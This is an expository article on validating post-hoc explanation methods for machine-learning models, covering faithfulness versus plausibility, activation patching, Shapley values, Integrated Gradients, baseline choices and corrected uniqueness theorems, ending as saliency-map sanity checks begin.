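# Formal guarantees and ground-truth validation for post-hoc explanation methods

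## What an explanation method claims, and two ways to check it

Post-hoc explanation methods take a trained machine-learning model and return an account of its behaviour or internal workings. They exist because training adjusts thousands or billions of numerical parameters until the model's outputs fit the training data, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. One alternative is to build a model whose rule a person can read from the start, such as a short decision tree. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in the ICML paper *Position*, prefer that alternative where it is feasible. They add that no such version is known for large language models and many other modern systems, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools for understanding them.

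### The model as a function, and three kinds of explanation

A trained model is a function *f* that takes an input *x*, a list of numbers, and returns an output *f*(*x*). For example, a bank's loan model might take an applicant's income, debt, years in the current job and postcode, and return an estimated probability of repayment. The bank lends if the estimate is 0.5 or above. One applicant scores 0.38, so the bank turns her down, and she asks why.

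One kind of answer, called a feature attribution, gives each input feature a number for its contribution to her score. The contributions are relative to a baseline, such as a typical past applicant, who scores 0.60. Her score is 0.22 lower, and the explanation divides this difference among the inputs, with −0.15 for debt, −0.09 for income, +0.02 for years in the job and nothing for postcode. When the features are the pixels of an image, researchers usually draw the numbers as a heat map and call it a saliency map.

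An attribution concerns one decision, but the bank's engineers may want to know how the model handles debt in general. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift in research, from why a model made a particular decision to how it solves a whole class of problems. For a neural network, the answer to the broader question is often a circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) treats the network as a graph *G* of components and connections, and defines a circuit *C* as a part of that graph that someone proposes is responsible for a behaviour. Holding everything outside *C* at constant values leaves a smaller function *f*_C. The claim is that *f*_C behaves like *f* on the task. In the loan model, *C* might consist of the income and debt inputs, one hidden unit that computes roughly their ratio,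 and the connection from that unit to the output.

A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look at a whole layer at once. If the layer has *m* units, their activations (the numbers they pass on) form a vector *h*(*x*) in an *m*-dimensional space, and a direction *v* in that space may stand for a concept. The projection *h*(*x*)·*v* measures how strongly the concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose activation vector would lie far along directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak". In the loan model, one direction might separate overstretched applicants from comfortable ones. The most discussed tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large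 learned dictionary.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store concepts as directions. It is usually stated in terms of "features" rather than concepts, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that defining a feature is not trivial. In "feature attribution", a feature is simply one entry of the input.

### Accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it refused her loan because of her debt. The loan officer finds this convincing, since heavy debt is a good reason to refuse a loan. Suppose also that the model is right and she would have defaulted. An engineer then sets the debt in her file to zero and runs the model again. The score stays at 0.38. The engineer restores the debt and replaces her postcode with the typical applicant's, and the score rises to 0.60. This evidence suggests that the model refused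 her because of where she lives.

The prediction was accurate, meaning that it matched the facts. The explanation was plausible but not faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. "Her postcode" would have been a faithful explanation, though the loan officer might well have thought it absurd. And if the model had wrongly refused a good borrower, a faithful explanation ought to be unconvincing, because the model's reason was bad.

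Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who could see whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations than without does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its output. Unfaithful explanations are most dangerous when important decisions depend on the model's reasons. In one of their examples, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, and assumes the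 explanation describes the model's reasoning.

They also doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so it will differ from the model on some inputs, and a critic who looks for a counterexample can expect to find one. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs.

Nobody can look up a network's reasoning process, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, by checking for properties that should accompany it. For instance, deleting the features that an explanation ranks highest should change the model's output, and randomising the model's parameters should change the explanation. As Moshkovitz and colleagues point out, a method can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that has faithfulness as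 a core theme, still calls it an open validation problem. A claim that a method is faithful therefore conveys little unless the reader knows which test supports it.

### Interventions, sufficiency and necessity

The engineer changed the applicant's inputs. Researchers can also replace an activation inside a network during a run and watch the output. This is called an intervention, or patching.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure for language models in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter chooses two prompts that differ in one fact, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and saves its activations. Next, the experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt, but overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the Colosseum run. If the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome",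 that component carries information about the landmark. The experimenter repeats this for the other components. The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can find. Because both prompts are in English and ask for a location, the swap will not reveal which parts of the model process the prompt's language or the fact that it concerns a place.

An intervention can run in two directions, each of which tests a different claim. Suppose a version of the loan model has a unit A that switches on for heavy debt and a unit B that switches on for a short time in the current job. The bank refuses an applicant who has both problems and lends to one who has neither.

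- Copy A's value from the refused run into the approved run. If the model now refuses, A is *sufficient* for the refusal.
- Copy A's value from the approved run into the refused run. If the model now approves, A was *necessary* for the refusal.

Neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. Suppose the model refuses when A *or* B is on. Switching A on produces a refusal, so A is sufficient, but switching A off while B is on changes nothing, so A is not necessary. If the model refuses only when A *and* B are both on, switching A off produces an approval, but switching on A alone does not produce a refusal. An experimenter who runs only one of the two tests can therefore miss part of the mechanism. The engineer who altered one input at a time ran the same risk, because when a model has two independent reasons to refuse, removing just one doesn't change its decision.

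This problem occurs in real language models. Some contain backup attention heads, which take over when an experimenter disables the head that normally does the job. (An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text.) Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, making the original head look much less important than it is.

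Current work puts numbers on both properties. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, study how a language model chooses "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Let *G* be the average log-probability of "is" minus that of "are". It has one value, *G*_key, on the singular sentences and another, *G*_keys, on the plural ones. For a set of components *C* in a run on the singular sentences, they compute

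- necessity = (*G*_key − *G*_avg) / *G*_key, where *G*_avg is the gap after replacing *C*'s activations with their average over many sentences;
- sufficiency = (*G*_key − *G*_swap) / (*G*_key − *G*_keys), where *G*_swap is the gap after replacing them with their values from the plural sentence.

A necessity of 1 means that averaging *C* out removes the preference for "is". A sufficiency of 1 means that swapping *C* has the same effect as changing "key" to "keys" in the prompt. Yao and colleagues test necessity with an average, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda would copy from a contrasting prompt, so a claim that a component is "necessary" should state how necessity was tested. In a model with about a billion parameters, Yao and colleagues find that 18 neurons and one attention head capture the main channel for this piece of grammar.

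*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) observes that the full model is trivially both necessary and sufficient for everything it does, so a circuit is informative only if it leaves out most of the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts the evidence for a circuit as strong only when patching the circuit restores the behaviour, removing it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves the behaviour, and all three results hold on examples not used to find the circuit.

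### Guarantees and known answers

All of these tests probe a model that nobody fully understands, and the experimenter has no independent answer to compare with the explanation. Formal guarantees and ground-truth validation offer stronger assurance.

A formal guarantee is a theorem, and it holds only under its assumptions. Some theorems about a method apply to any model. An example is a proof that the method's attributions always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's, which is one of the axioms this line of research began with. Other theorems apply only to a class of models. If the loan model is linear, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Moving debt from the baseline value to the applicant's value then changes the score by the weight times the difference, whatever her other inputs are, which leaves little room to dispute debt's contribution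 once a baseline is chosen. This is not true of neural networks in general, because the effect of changing debt can depend on the other inputs.

A theorem can also concern one trained model. Hadad and colleagues use verification software to prove statements of the form ‖*f*_C(*z*) − *f*(*z*)‖ ≤ δ for every input *z* in a region *Z*, which means that the circuit's output differs from the full network's by at most a tolerance δ throughout that region. For the loan model, *Z* might contain every applicant whose income is within £1,000 of the refused woman's and whose debt is within £500 of hers. The proof would cover all of these applicants, including those the model has never been run on, but it would not cover someone earning £2,000 more than she does.

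When a guarantee is weak, the problem is usually the property it guarantees. A method that attributed the entire gap to income, for every applicant and every model, would satisfy the adding-up rule but be useless. Moshkovitz and colleagues make a related point when they distinguish proof that a property holds from evidence that an explanation is useful.

Validation against ground truth is an experiment. Researchers build a loan model whose correct explanation they already know, either by writing its rule by hand or by training it on artificial records in which only the postcode predicts repayment (a "planted" pattern). They then run the explanation method and check whether it picks out the postcode. The worthless method fails this test. A success is harder to interpret because it shows only that the method works on the models tested. A method that recovers a planted rule from four inputs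 may still fail on a real bank's model with four hundred, so applying the result to the bank's model requires judging that the two models are alike in the ways that affect the method. A model trained on planted data may also have learned something other than the intended rule.

### The state of the field in 2026

Definitions and agreed tests are less common than methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues collected 617 explainability papers published at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution, 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve, and about 56% claimed to test faithfulness.

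A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced these counts by answering 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claims. The researchers checked 25 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). That is only about one check per question, so the individual percentages are rough, but an error rate of about 12% would not close the gap between 77% and 11%. The sample also includes more than post-hoc methods. Only about a quarter of the papers claimed to be mainly about explaining black-box models after the fact, and about half were mainly about models built to be interpretable.

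The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, about 70% of them academics. Of the 34 respondents, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The same share had judged correctness by comparing explanations with expert knowledge, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this measures plausibility. Another 14.7% had not checked because the explanations fitted their expectations. Still, about three quarters rated the methods as moderately or significantly helpful. These figures are imprecise because the sample was small and the volunteers may have been more willing to respond if they liked the tools.

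Moshkovitz and colleagues do not think the lack of theory in explanation research can be excused on the grounds that machine learning usually develops methods first and theory later. Deep learning could do without theory for a while because predictive performance visibly improved on shared benchmarks, whereas explanation research lacks a clear empirical signal of progress. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, his retrospective on the paper, Srinivas (2026) hopes the field will find its counterpart to ImageNet, the image-classification challenge that became a measure of progress in computer vision.

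## Axioms as the first guarantees, to 2017 and after

Researchers who wanted to attribute a deep network's outputs to its inputs soon found that they had no agreed way to test an attribution. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) discuss the deletion test for images, which alters the top-ranked pixels and checks whether the model's score falls. If it does, the attribution may have found the right pixels, but the score may also have fallen because the altered image is unlike the training images. The three researchers report that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or side effects of altering the data.

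The axiomatic approach starts from axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution should have, and looks for methods that satisfy all of them. If only one method satisfied a short, uncontroversial list of axioms, there would be a strong case that its attributions were correct, even without ground truth to compare them with. Game theory already had a uniqueness theorem of this kind.

### Shapley's division of a joint payoff

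In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing what a group of people earn together. Suppose there are *n* players, and any subset *S* of them (a coalition) can earn *v*(*S*), with *v*(∅) = 0. When player *i* joins *S*, the payoff changes by the player's marginal contribution, *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*). This amount depends on who is already there. Shapley's rule lets the players arrive in every possible order and pays each of them their average marginal contribution:

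φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions *S* that do not contain *i*. The fraction is the share of the *n*! orders in which exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, set out the properties that characterise the rule:

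- *Efficiency*: the payments add up to what the whole group earns.
- *Symmetry*: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition receive the same payment.
- *Dummy*: a player who never adds anything receives nothing.
- *Additivity*: a player's payment in the sum of two games is the sum of the player's payments in each.

No other rule satisfies all four axioms. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) sketches the proof, which starts with simple games where a coalition earns 1 if it contains every member of a chosen team *T* and 0 otherwise. Players outside *T* never add anything, so by the dummy axiom they receive nothing. Players inside *T* are interchangeable, so by symmetry they receive equal amounts, and by efficiency those amounts add up to 1, which gives each member 1/|*T*|. If the team earns *c* instead of 1, the same argument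 gives each member *c*/|*T*|. Every game with *n* players is a sum of such team games in exactly one way, so additivity determines what each player receives in every game.

For example, suppose two players can earn 1 each on their own and 3 together. This game is the sum of three team games: player 1 brings in 1, player 2 brings in 1, and the pair brings in an extra 1. They split the extra 1 equally, so each receives 1.5.

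Additivity is needed to exclude other ways of dividing the total, but it is arguably the hardest axiom to defend because the sum of two games has no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues cite Osborne and Rubinstein, who call it "not nearly so innocent as the other two" in their textbook. Without additivity, a rule could give dummies nothing and divide the total equally among everyone else. For a loan model that uses debt and income, that rule would give both features the same number even if debt mattered ten times as much.

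### Features as players

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied Shapley's rule to machine learning under the name SHAP, with the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. They noticed that six existing explanation methods all explained an output as a sum φ₀ + φ₁*z*₁ + … + φₙ*z*ₙ, where *z*ᵢ is 1 when feature *i* is present and 0 when absent. One of the six was LIME, which runs the model on altered copies of an input and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Another was DeepLIFT, which takes the change in output relative to a baseline and passes it back through the network layer by layer.

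Lundberg and Lee wanted such a sum to have three properties. *Local accuracy* means that the terms add up to the model's output, which is completeness with φ₀ as the baseline output. *Missingness* means that an absent feature gets zero. *Consistency* means that if a feature's marginal contribution is at least as large in a second model as in the first, whatever other features are present, its attribution is at least as large too. Their theorem was that only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME fails local accuracy or consistency because its designers chose its regression weights by rule of thumb.

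They also worked out which weights would repair LIME. With *M* features, a copy that keeps *s* of them should get the weight

(*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, *s*) · *s* · (*M* − *s*) ],

where C(*M*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* features out of *M*. A regression over all the copies then returns exactly the Shapley values. This was a practical gain, because the original formula needs the payoff of every coalition (more than a million for 20 features), whereas a regression can estimate the values from a sample of copies.

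### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues used calculus. The gradient ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ measures how the output responds to a tiny change in feature *i*, and in a linear model it is the feature's coefficient. In a network, however, the gradient can be misleading. For example, the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*) rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output has risen by 1, but the gradient at the input is zero. An attribution based on that gradient would therefore be zero for the only feature. This violates the axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity, which requires a feature to get a non-zero attribution when the input and baseline differ only in that feature and the outputs differ.

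Their method, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along the whole straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x*:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ at the point *x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)] d*t*

In the flat example the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. A computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at 20 to 300 points along the line. Since the method satisfies completeness, users can check whether they used enough points by comparing the total with *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′).

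Integrated Gradients also satisfies linearity, dummy and a version of symmetry. A further axiom, implementation invariance, has no counterpart in Shapley's list. It requires that two networks with the same output on every input receive the same attributions. DeepLIFT fails it, and so does Deep SHAP, a SHAP variant that applies Shapley's rule one layer at a time. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) illustrates the failure with *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, where the input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is all zeros. If the network multiplies *x*₁ and *x*₂ first, Deep SHAP gives (¼, ¼, ½). If it multiplies *x*₂ and *x*₃ first, Deep SHAP gives (½, ¼, ¼). The function is the same in both cases, and applying Shapley's rule to the whole function gives each feature a third. The axiom also limits what a method can show about circuits, because a method that satisfies it cannot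 distinguish two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

Every path from the baseline to the input, straight or not, defines its own attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only these path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that the straight line is the only single path that treats symmetric features alike. They acknowledged that at least one method that averages over several paths also treats symmetric features alike. It switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages over all *n*! orders. This is Shapley's rule with baseline values standing in for absent features, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley.

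### Two unique answers to the same question

The function *f* = *x*₁*x*₂² rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). The problem is how much of this rise to attribute to each feature.

For Baseline Shapley, the payoffs are *f*(1, 0) = 0, *f*(0, 1) = 0 and *f*(1, 1) = 1. Whichever feature is added second gets the full 1, so averaging over the two orders gives (½, ½). For Integrated Gradients, both features equal *t* at each point of the line. The gradient for *x*₁ is *x*₂² = *t*², which integrates to ⅓, and the gradient for *x*₂ is 2*x*₁*x*₂ = 2*t*², which integrates to ⅔, so the attribution is (⅓, ⅔). Both attributions satisfy completeness, and each method has its own uniqueness theorem.

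The theorems are about different objects, so they do not contradict each other. Shapley's theorem concerns games in which a player is either in or out, so its rule uses only the four corners of the square between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The functions *x*₁*x*₂, *x*₁²*x*₂ and *x*₁*x*₂² agree at all four corners, so they define the same game. The two players in that game are interchangeable and therefore get equal shares. Integrated Gradients also uses the values between the corners, where *x*₂ has the steeper effect in *x*₁*x*₂². Its symmetry axiom applies only when swapping the two features leaves the function unchanged everywhere, which is not true of *x*₁*x*₂².

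Sundararajan and Najmi describe a construction that joins the two methods. Split each feature's move from baseline to input into *m* equal steps, treat every step as a separate player, apply Shapley's rule, and add up the shares of each feature's steps. For *x*₁*x*₂² this gives *x*₁ a total of (2*m* + 1)/(6*m*):

| Steps per feature | Share of *x*₁ | Share of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Baseline Shapley) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
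| 2 | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| 10 | 0.350 | 0.650 |
| Limit (Integrated Gradients) | 0.333 | 0.667 |

The axioms shared by Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley do not determine how finely to divide the change from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and Najmi separate the methods by adding further axioms. Proportionality requires that if the function depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the features' values. For (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, which matches the five-to-one ratio of the features, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Demand monotonicity requires that if the output never falls when a feature rises, the feature's attribution does not fall either. Proportionality leads to Integrated Gradients and demand monotonicity to Baseline Shapley, so the disagreement is now about which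 axiom to adopt.

Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley can divide credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(*x*₁, *x*₂), the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients credits everything to *x*₁, the feature that limits the output, while Baseline Shapley splits the credit equally. It is not obvious how to choose between these answers, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference "somewhat subjective". Their stronger reasons for using Integrated Gradients on images are practical. Baseline Shapley switches pixels one at a time from the baseline to the picture, and the 10,000 pixels of a 100 by 100 picture can be switched in far too many orders to enumerate. The switching also produces patchworks of the picture and the baseline unlike anything in the training data.

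### What it means to leave a feature out

Shapley's theorem takes the payoffs *v*(*S*) as given. For a model, someone has to define them, because the loan model cannot run with the debt field missing. Baseline Shapley replaces each missing feature with a single baseline value. Two other common choices average over many values. The *marginal* choice (Kumar and colleagues call it interventional) draws the missing features from the population regardless of the features that are present. The *conditional* choice draws them only from cases that match those present.

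The two averages are equal when the features are statistically independent, but otherwise they can differ even for very simple models. For example, suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ record the same toss of a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The model is *f* = *x*₁ and the input is (1, 1).

| Features present | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *x*₁ only | 1 | 1 |
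| *x*₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal and conditional attributions differ because of the third row. A marginal average ignores the link between the features, so the expected output stays at 0.5 when *x*₂ is known. A conditional average uses the link, so knowing that *x*₂ is heads makes the output certain. The marginal attributions are (0.5, 0) and the conditional ones are (0.25, 0.25). Both are Shapley values, and both add up to 0.5, the output minus the average output.

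Which attribution is right depends on what it is for. An engineer who wants to know which inputs the model uses will prefer the marginal attribution, (0.5, 0), because the model does not use *x*₂. An auditor may prefer the conditional attribution. Kumar and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which a lender uses an innocuous feature as a stand-in for a protected one. If *x*₁ is an applicant's postcode and *x*₂ her ethnic group, only the conditional attribution exposes the connection.

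They argue that each choice brings serious problems. Conditional attributions depend on which features the analyst counts as players. If the analyst leaves *x*₂ off the list in the coin example, *x*₁ gets 0.5. If the analyst adds a third copy of the toss, each copy gets a sixth. Two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore report different attributions for the protected feature. Frye and colleagues propose averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so that a redundant effect gets nothing. The analyst then needs to know what causes what, and Kumar and colleagues consider the method's sensitivity to such knowledge a significant limitation.

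Marginal attributions run the model on impossible cases, such as a coin in the coin example that landed heads according to one feature and tails according to the other. A model has learned nothing about such cases, but its behaviour on them still affects the explanation. Kumar and colleagues point to work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones that SHAP's regression method generates, and the resulting explanations looked fair.

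Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but their regression method assumes independent features and so computes marginal ones. Sundararajan and Najmi applied the definition literally, averaging over matching records in the training data. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. It used only three of the ten available features, but the conditional attributions for the other seven were not zero.

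Sparse data is part of the reason. If no other patient shares any of this patient's exact measurements, fixing a single feature leaves only the patient's own record. The first feature in each order is then credited with the entire difference between this prediction and the average, so every feature ends up with an equal share, whatever the model computes. Averaging over similar rather than identical patients helps, but requires deciding how similar they must be. Shapley's theorem still holds. The dummy axiom guarantees zero credit only for a feature that adds nothing to *v*, and a feature can add to a conditional *v* even if the model never uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the various choices give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

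A single baseline avoids averages, but the user has to choose it. In the example of *x*₁*x*₂², moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0, 1) leaves the total at 1, but both methods then give all of it to *x*₁ because *x*₂ no longer differs from its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero score and no signal, such as a black image. But every black pixel in the input then equals its baseline and gets zero attribution, even in a picture of a blackbird, where black pixels show the bird. Others have proposed averaging over a black and a white baseline, over random noise, or over training images.

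For loans, Sundararajan and Najmi see the freedom to choose a baseline as useful. If the baseline shares the applicant's age, age receives no attribution, and the explanation concentrates on things she can change. But a positive attribution does not mean that increasing a feature would raise the score. Kumar and colleagues give the example *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* follows a standard normal distribution and the average output is 0. Someone with *x* = 1 scores 2, so the attribution to *x* is +2, but 2 is the maximum and any change to *x* lowers the score.

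### Repairs to the uniqueness theorems

Some of the original theorems were also wrong as stated. Lundberg and Lee adapted a game theory result by Young, who characterised Shapley values using symmetry and counterparts of local accuracy and consistency, but they claimed that symmetry was redundant for explanations. Sundararajan and Najmi showed that it was not, and van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample with two features. Each feature alone produces a payoff of 1, and both together produce a payoff of 3. The attribution method starts with both present, removes feature 1 and then feature 2, and credits each with the resulting drop in payoff. Feature 1 gets 2 and feature 2 gets 1, although the features play identical roles and Shapley's rule would give each of them 1.5. If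 features are always removed in the same order, this method has all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties.

Van Batenburg restores symmetry to the list, restricts both symmetry and consistency to the features that are present, and proves the corrected theorem in full. The repair is easy, and few users would want a method that depends on an arbitrary order. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy published in July 2026, still states the theorem with only the three original properties.

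Sundararajan and colleagues took their claim about path methods, such as Integrated Gradients, from Friedman's work on sharing a project's cost among its users. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that Friedman's theorem assumes the cost never falls when a user demands more and no user's share is negative. A neural network's output can fall as well as rise, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, and the theorem does not apply.

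A path that doubles back can give a feature a negative attribution even when raising that feature never lowers the output between the baseline and the input. For *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), one such path is (0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1) → (0, 1) → (0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1). The output rises by 1 each time *x*₂ rises, falls by 1 when *x*₁ falls, and does not change at the other steps. Crediting each change to the feature that moved gives −1 to *x*₁ and 2 to *x*₂. These attributions sum to the correct total, and the method satisfies dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. No average over paths that move steadily from the baseline to the input could produce this result, so the axioms admit more methods than the 2017 claim allowed.

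Lundstrom and colleagues found the same gap in two other uniqueness claims, one by Xu and colleagues and one by Sundararajan and Najmi. They closed it by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as the features move from their baseline values towards their actual ones. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over steady paths. For networks with kinks, such as those built from ReLU units, the result holds under an extra condition that keeps the paths from running along the kinks.

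The repaired theorem still allows a large family of methods, including both Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley. Adding symmetry does not narrow this family to the straight-line path. Lundstrom and colleagues credit Lerma and Lucas with observing that other single-path methods satisfy all the 2017 axioms and are easy to construct. The symmetry axiom applies only where the symmetric features have equal values, so the path can bend for other inputs. Singling out Integrated Gradients requires further axioms, such as proportionality. A 2023 follow-up, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, offers four ways to choose them.

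### Where the methods agree

Most of these disputes disappear when the model is additive, meaning that *f*(*x*) = *b* + *g*₁(*x*₁) + … + *g*ₙ(*x*ₙ). Under the marginal choice, adding feature *i* to a coalition changes the payoff by *g*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) minus the population average of *g*ᵢ, whichever features the coalition already contains. Averaging over orders therefore has no effect, and SHAP recovers each term of the model up to a constant. Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley do too, both returning *g*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − *g*ᵢ(*x*′ᵢ).

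Assuming independent features, Lundberg and Lee derive the SHAP attribution for a linear model with weights *w*ᵢ as *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − E[*x*ᵢ]), where E[*x*ᵢ] is the feature's average. If the loan score drops by 0.01 for every extra £1,000 of debt, and the refused applicant owes £15,000 more than average, the attribution to debt is −0.15. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, credit Bordt and von Luxburg with the result for additive models, and Garreau and von Luxburg with proving that LIME recovers the coefficients of a linear model.

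The proviso about averages is essential even here. The coin model *f* = *x*₁ is linear, but conditional SHAP assigns half the credit to a feature with a coefficient of zero.

The guarantee no longer holds when features interact. Kumar and colleagues consider a product of independent features, each with a mean of zero. If any feature is absent, the expected product is zero, so only the full set can have a nonzero value, and every feature gets an equal share of the output. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, although one value is a hundred times the other.

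Günther and colleagues explain more generally why the guarantees hold only for simple models. Suppose we know that a model belongs to some class, and we see its prediction for one input together with an explanation. They call the explanation informative if the models compatible with both form a less complex set than those compatible with the prediction alone. They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random noise. SHAP explanations are not informative for decision trees in general, but they are for shallow trees. The result applies to explanations of single predictions on tabular data, which is what SHAP is mostly used for.

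### The case for axioms

Axioms are still good at rejecting methods. Plain gradients fail sensitivity, and Deep SHAP and DeepLIFT fail implementation invariance. The worthless method that assigns every gap entirely to income fails the dummy axiom when a model ignores income. In each case a small example is enough to show the failure, without any judgement about whether a heat map looks sensible. Sundararajan and colleagues claim that their approach rules out artefacts of the attribution method, but they make no such claim about artefacts that come from the data or the network. Even that seems slightly too strong, since the baseline and the path are part of the method and affect every number it produces.

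Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in their survey of the theory, *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, that theory is the more promising way to compare methods because no empirical test of faithfulness is generally accepted as objective. Part of that comparison is writing different methods in a common form, so that a reader can see which decisions separate them. Shapley values and several methods that hide parts of the input all compute a weighted average of changes in the output, and they differ only in the weights and in what replaces the hidden parts.

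Deng and colleagues go further and treat the uniqueness of Shapley values as strong justification for their faithfulness. The coin example is evidence against this, because two different attributions both satisfy Shapley's axioms there. Other results also count against it. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing on some questions about a model. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs models in which logically irrelevant features get larger Shapley values than relevant ones.

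The more modest defence of axioms is that they make assumptions explicit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes this defence. It lists a fixed value function among the assumptions of the SHAP theorem, notes that the choice of function has consequences, and proposes a checklist for reporting attributions. For the refused applicant, "−0.15 for debt" is incomplete until the bank adds which features it counted as players, which baseline or population it compared her with, and whether its averages were marginal or conditional.

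## Randomisation and deletion tests for saliency maps, from 2018

Axioms ruled out some attribution methods but left many others. Researchers could not compare the remaining methods against a correct heat map for a trained image classifier, because nobody had one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a weaker check that doesn't need a correct map. If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the map.

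"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" raised the concern that people were judging saliency maps by eye. An edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image, uses neither a model nor training data, yet its output closely resembles the maps from several saliency methods. Someone who sees a crisp outline of a bird may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, even though the outline would look much the same for any network.

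### Randomising the weights and the labels

To test whether a saliency map depends on the network's weights, the experimenter computes a map for an image, replaces the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and computes the map again. The experimenter then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until the whole network is random, recomputing the map at each step. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 steps to Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and to smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing). They also randomised each layer on its own, leaving the others intact.

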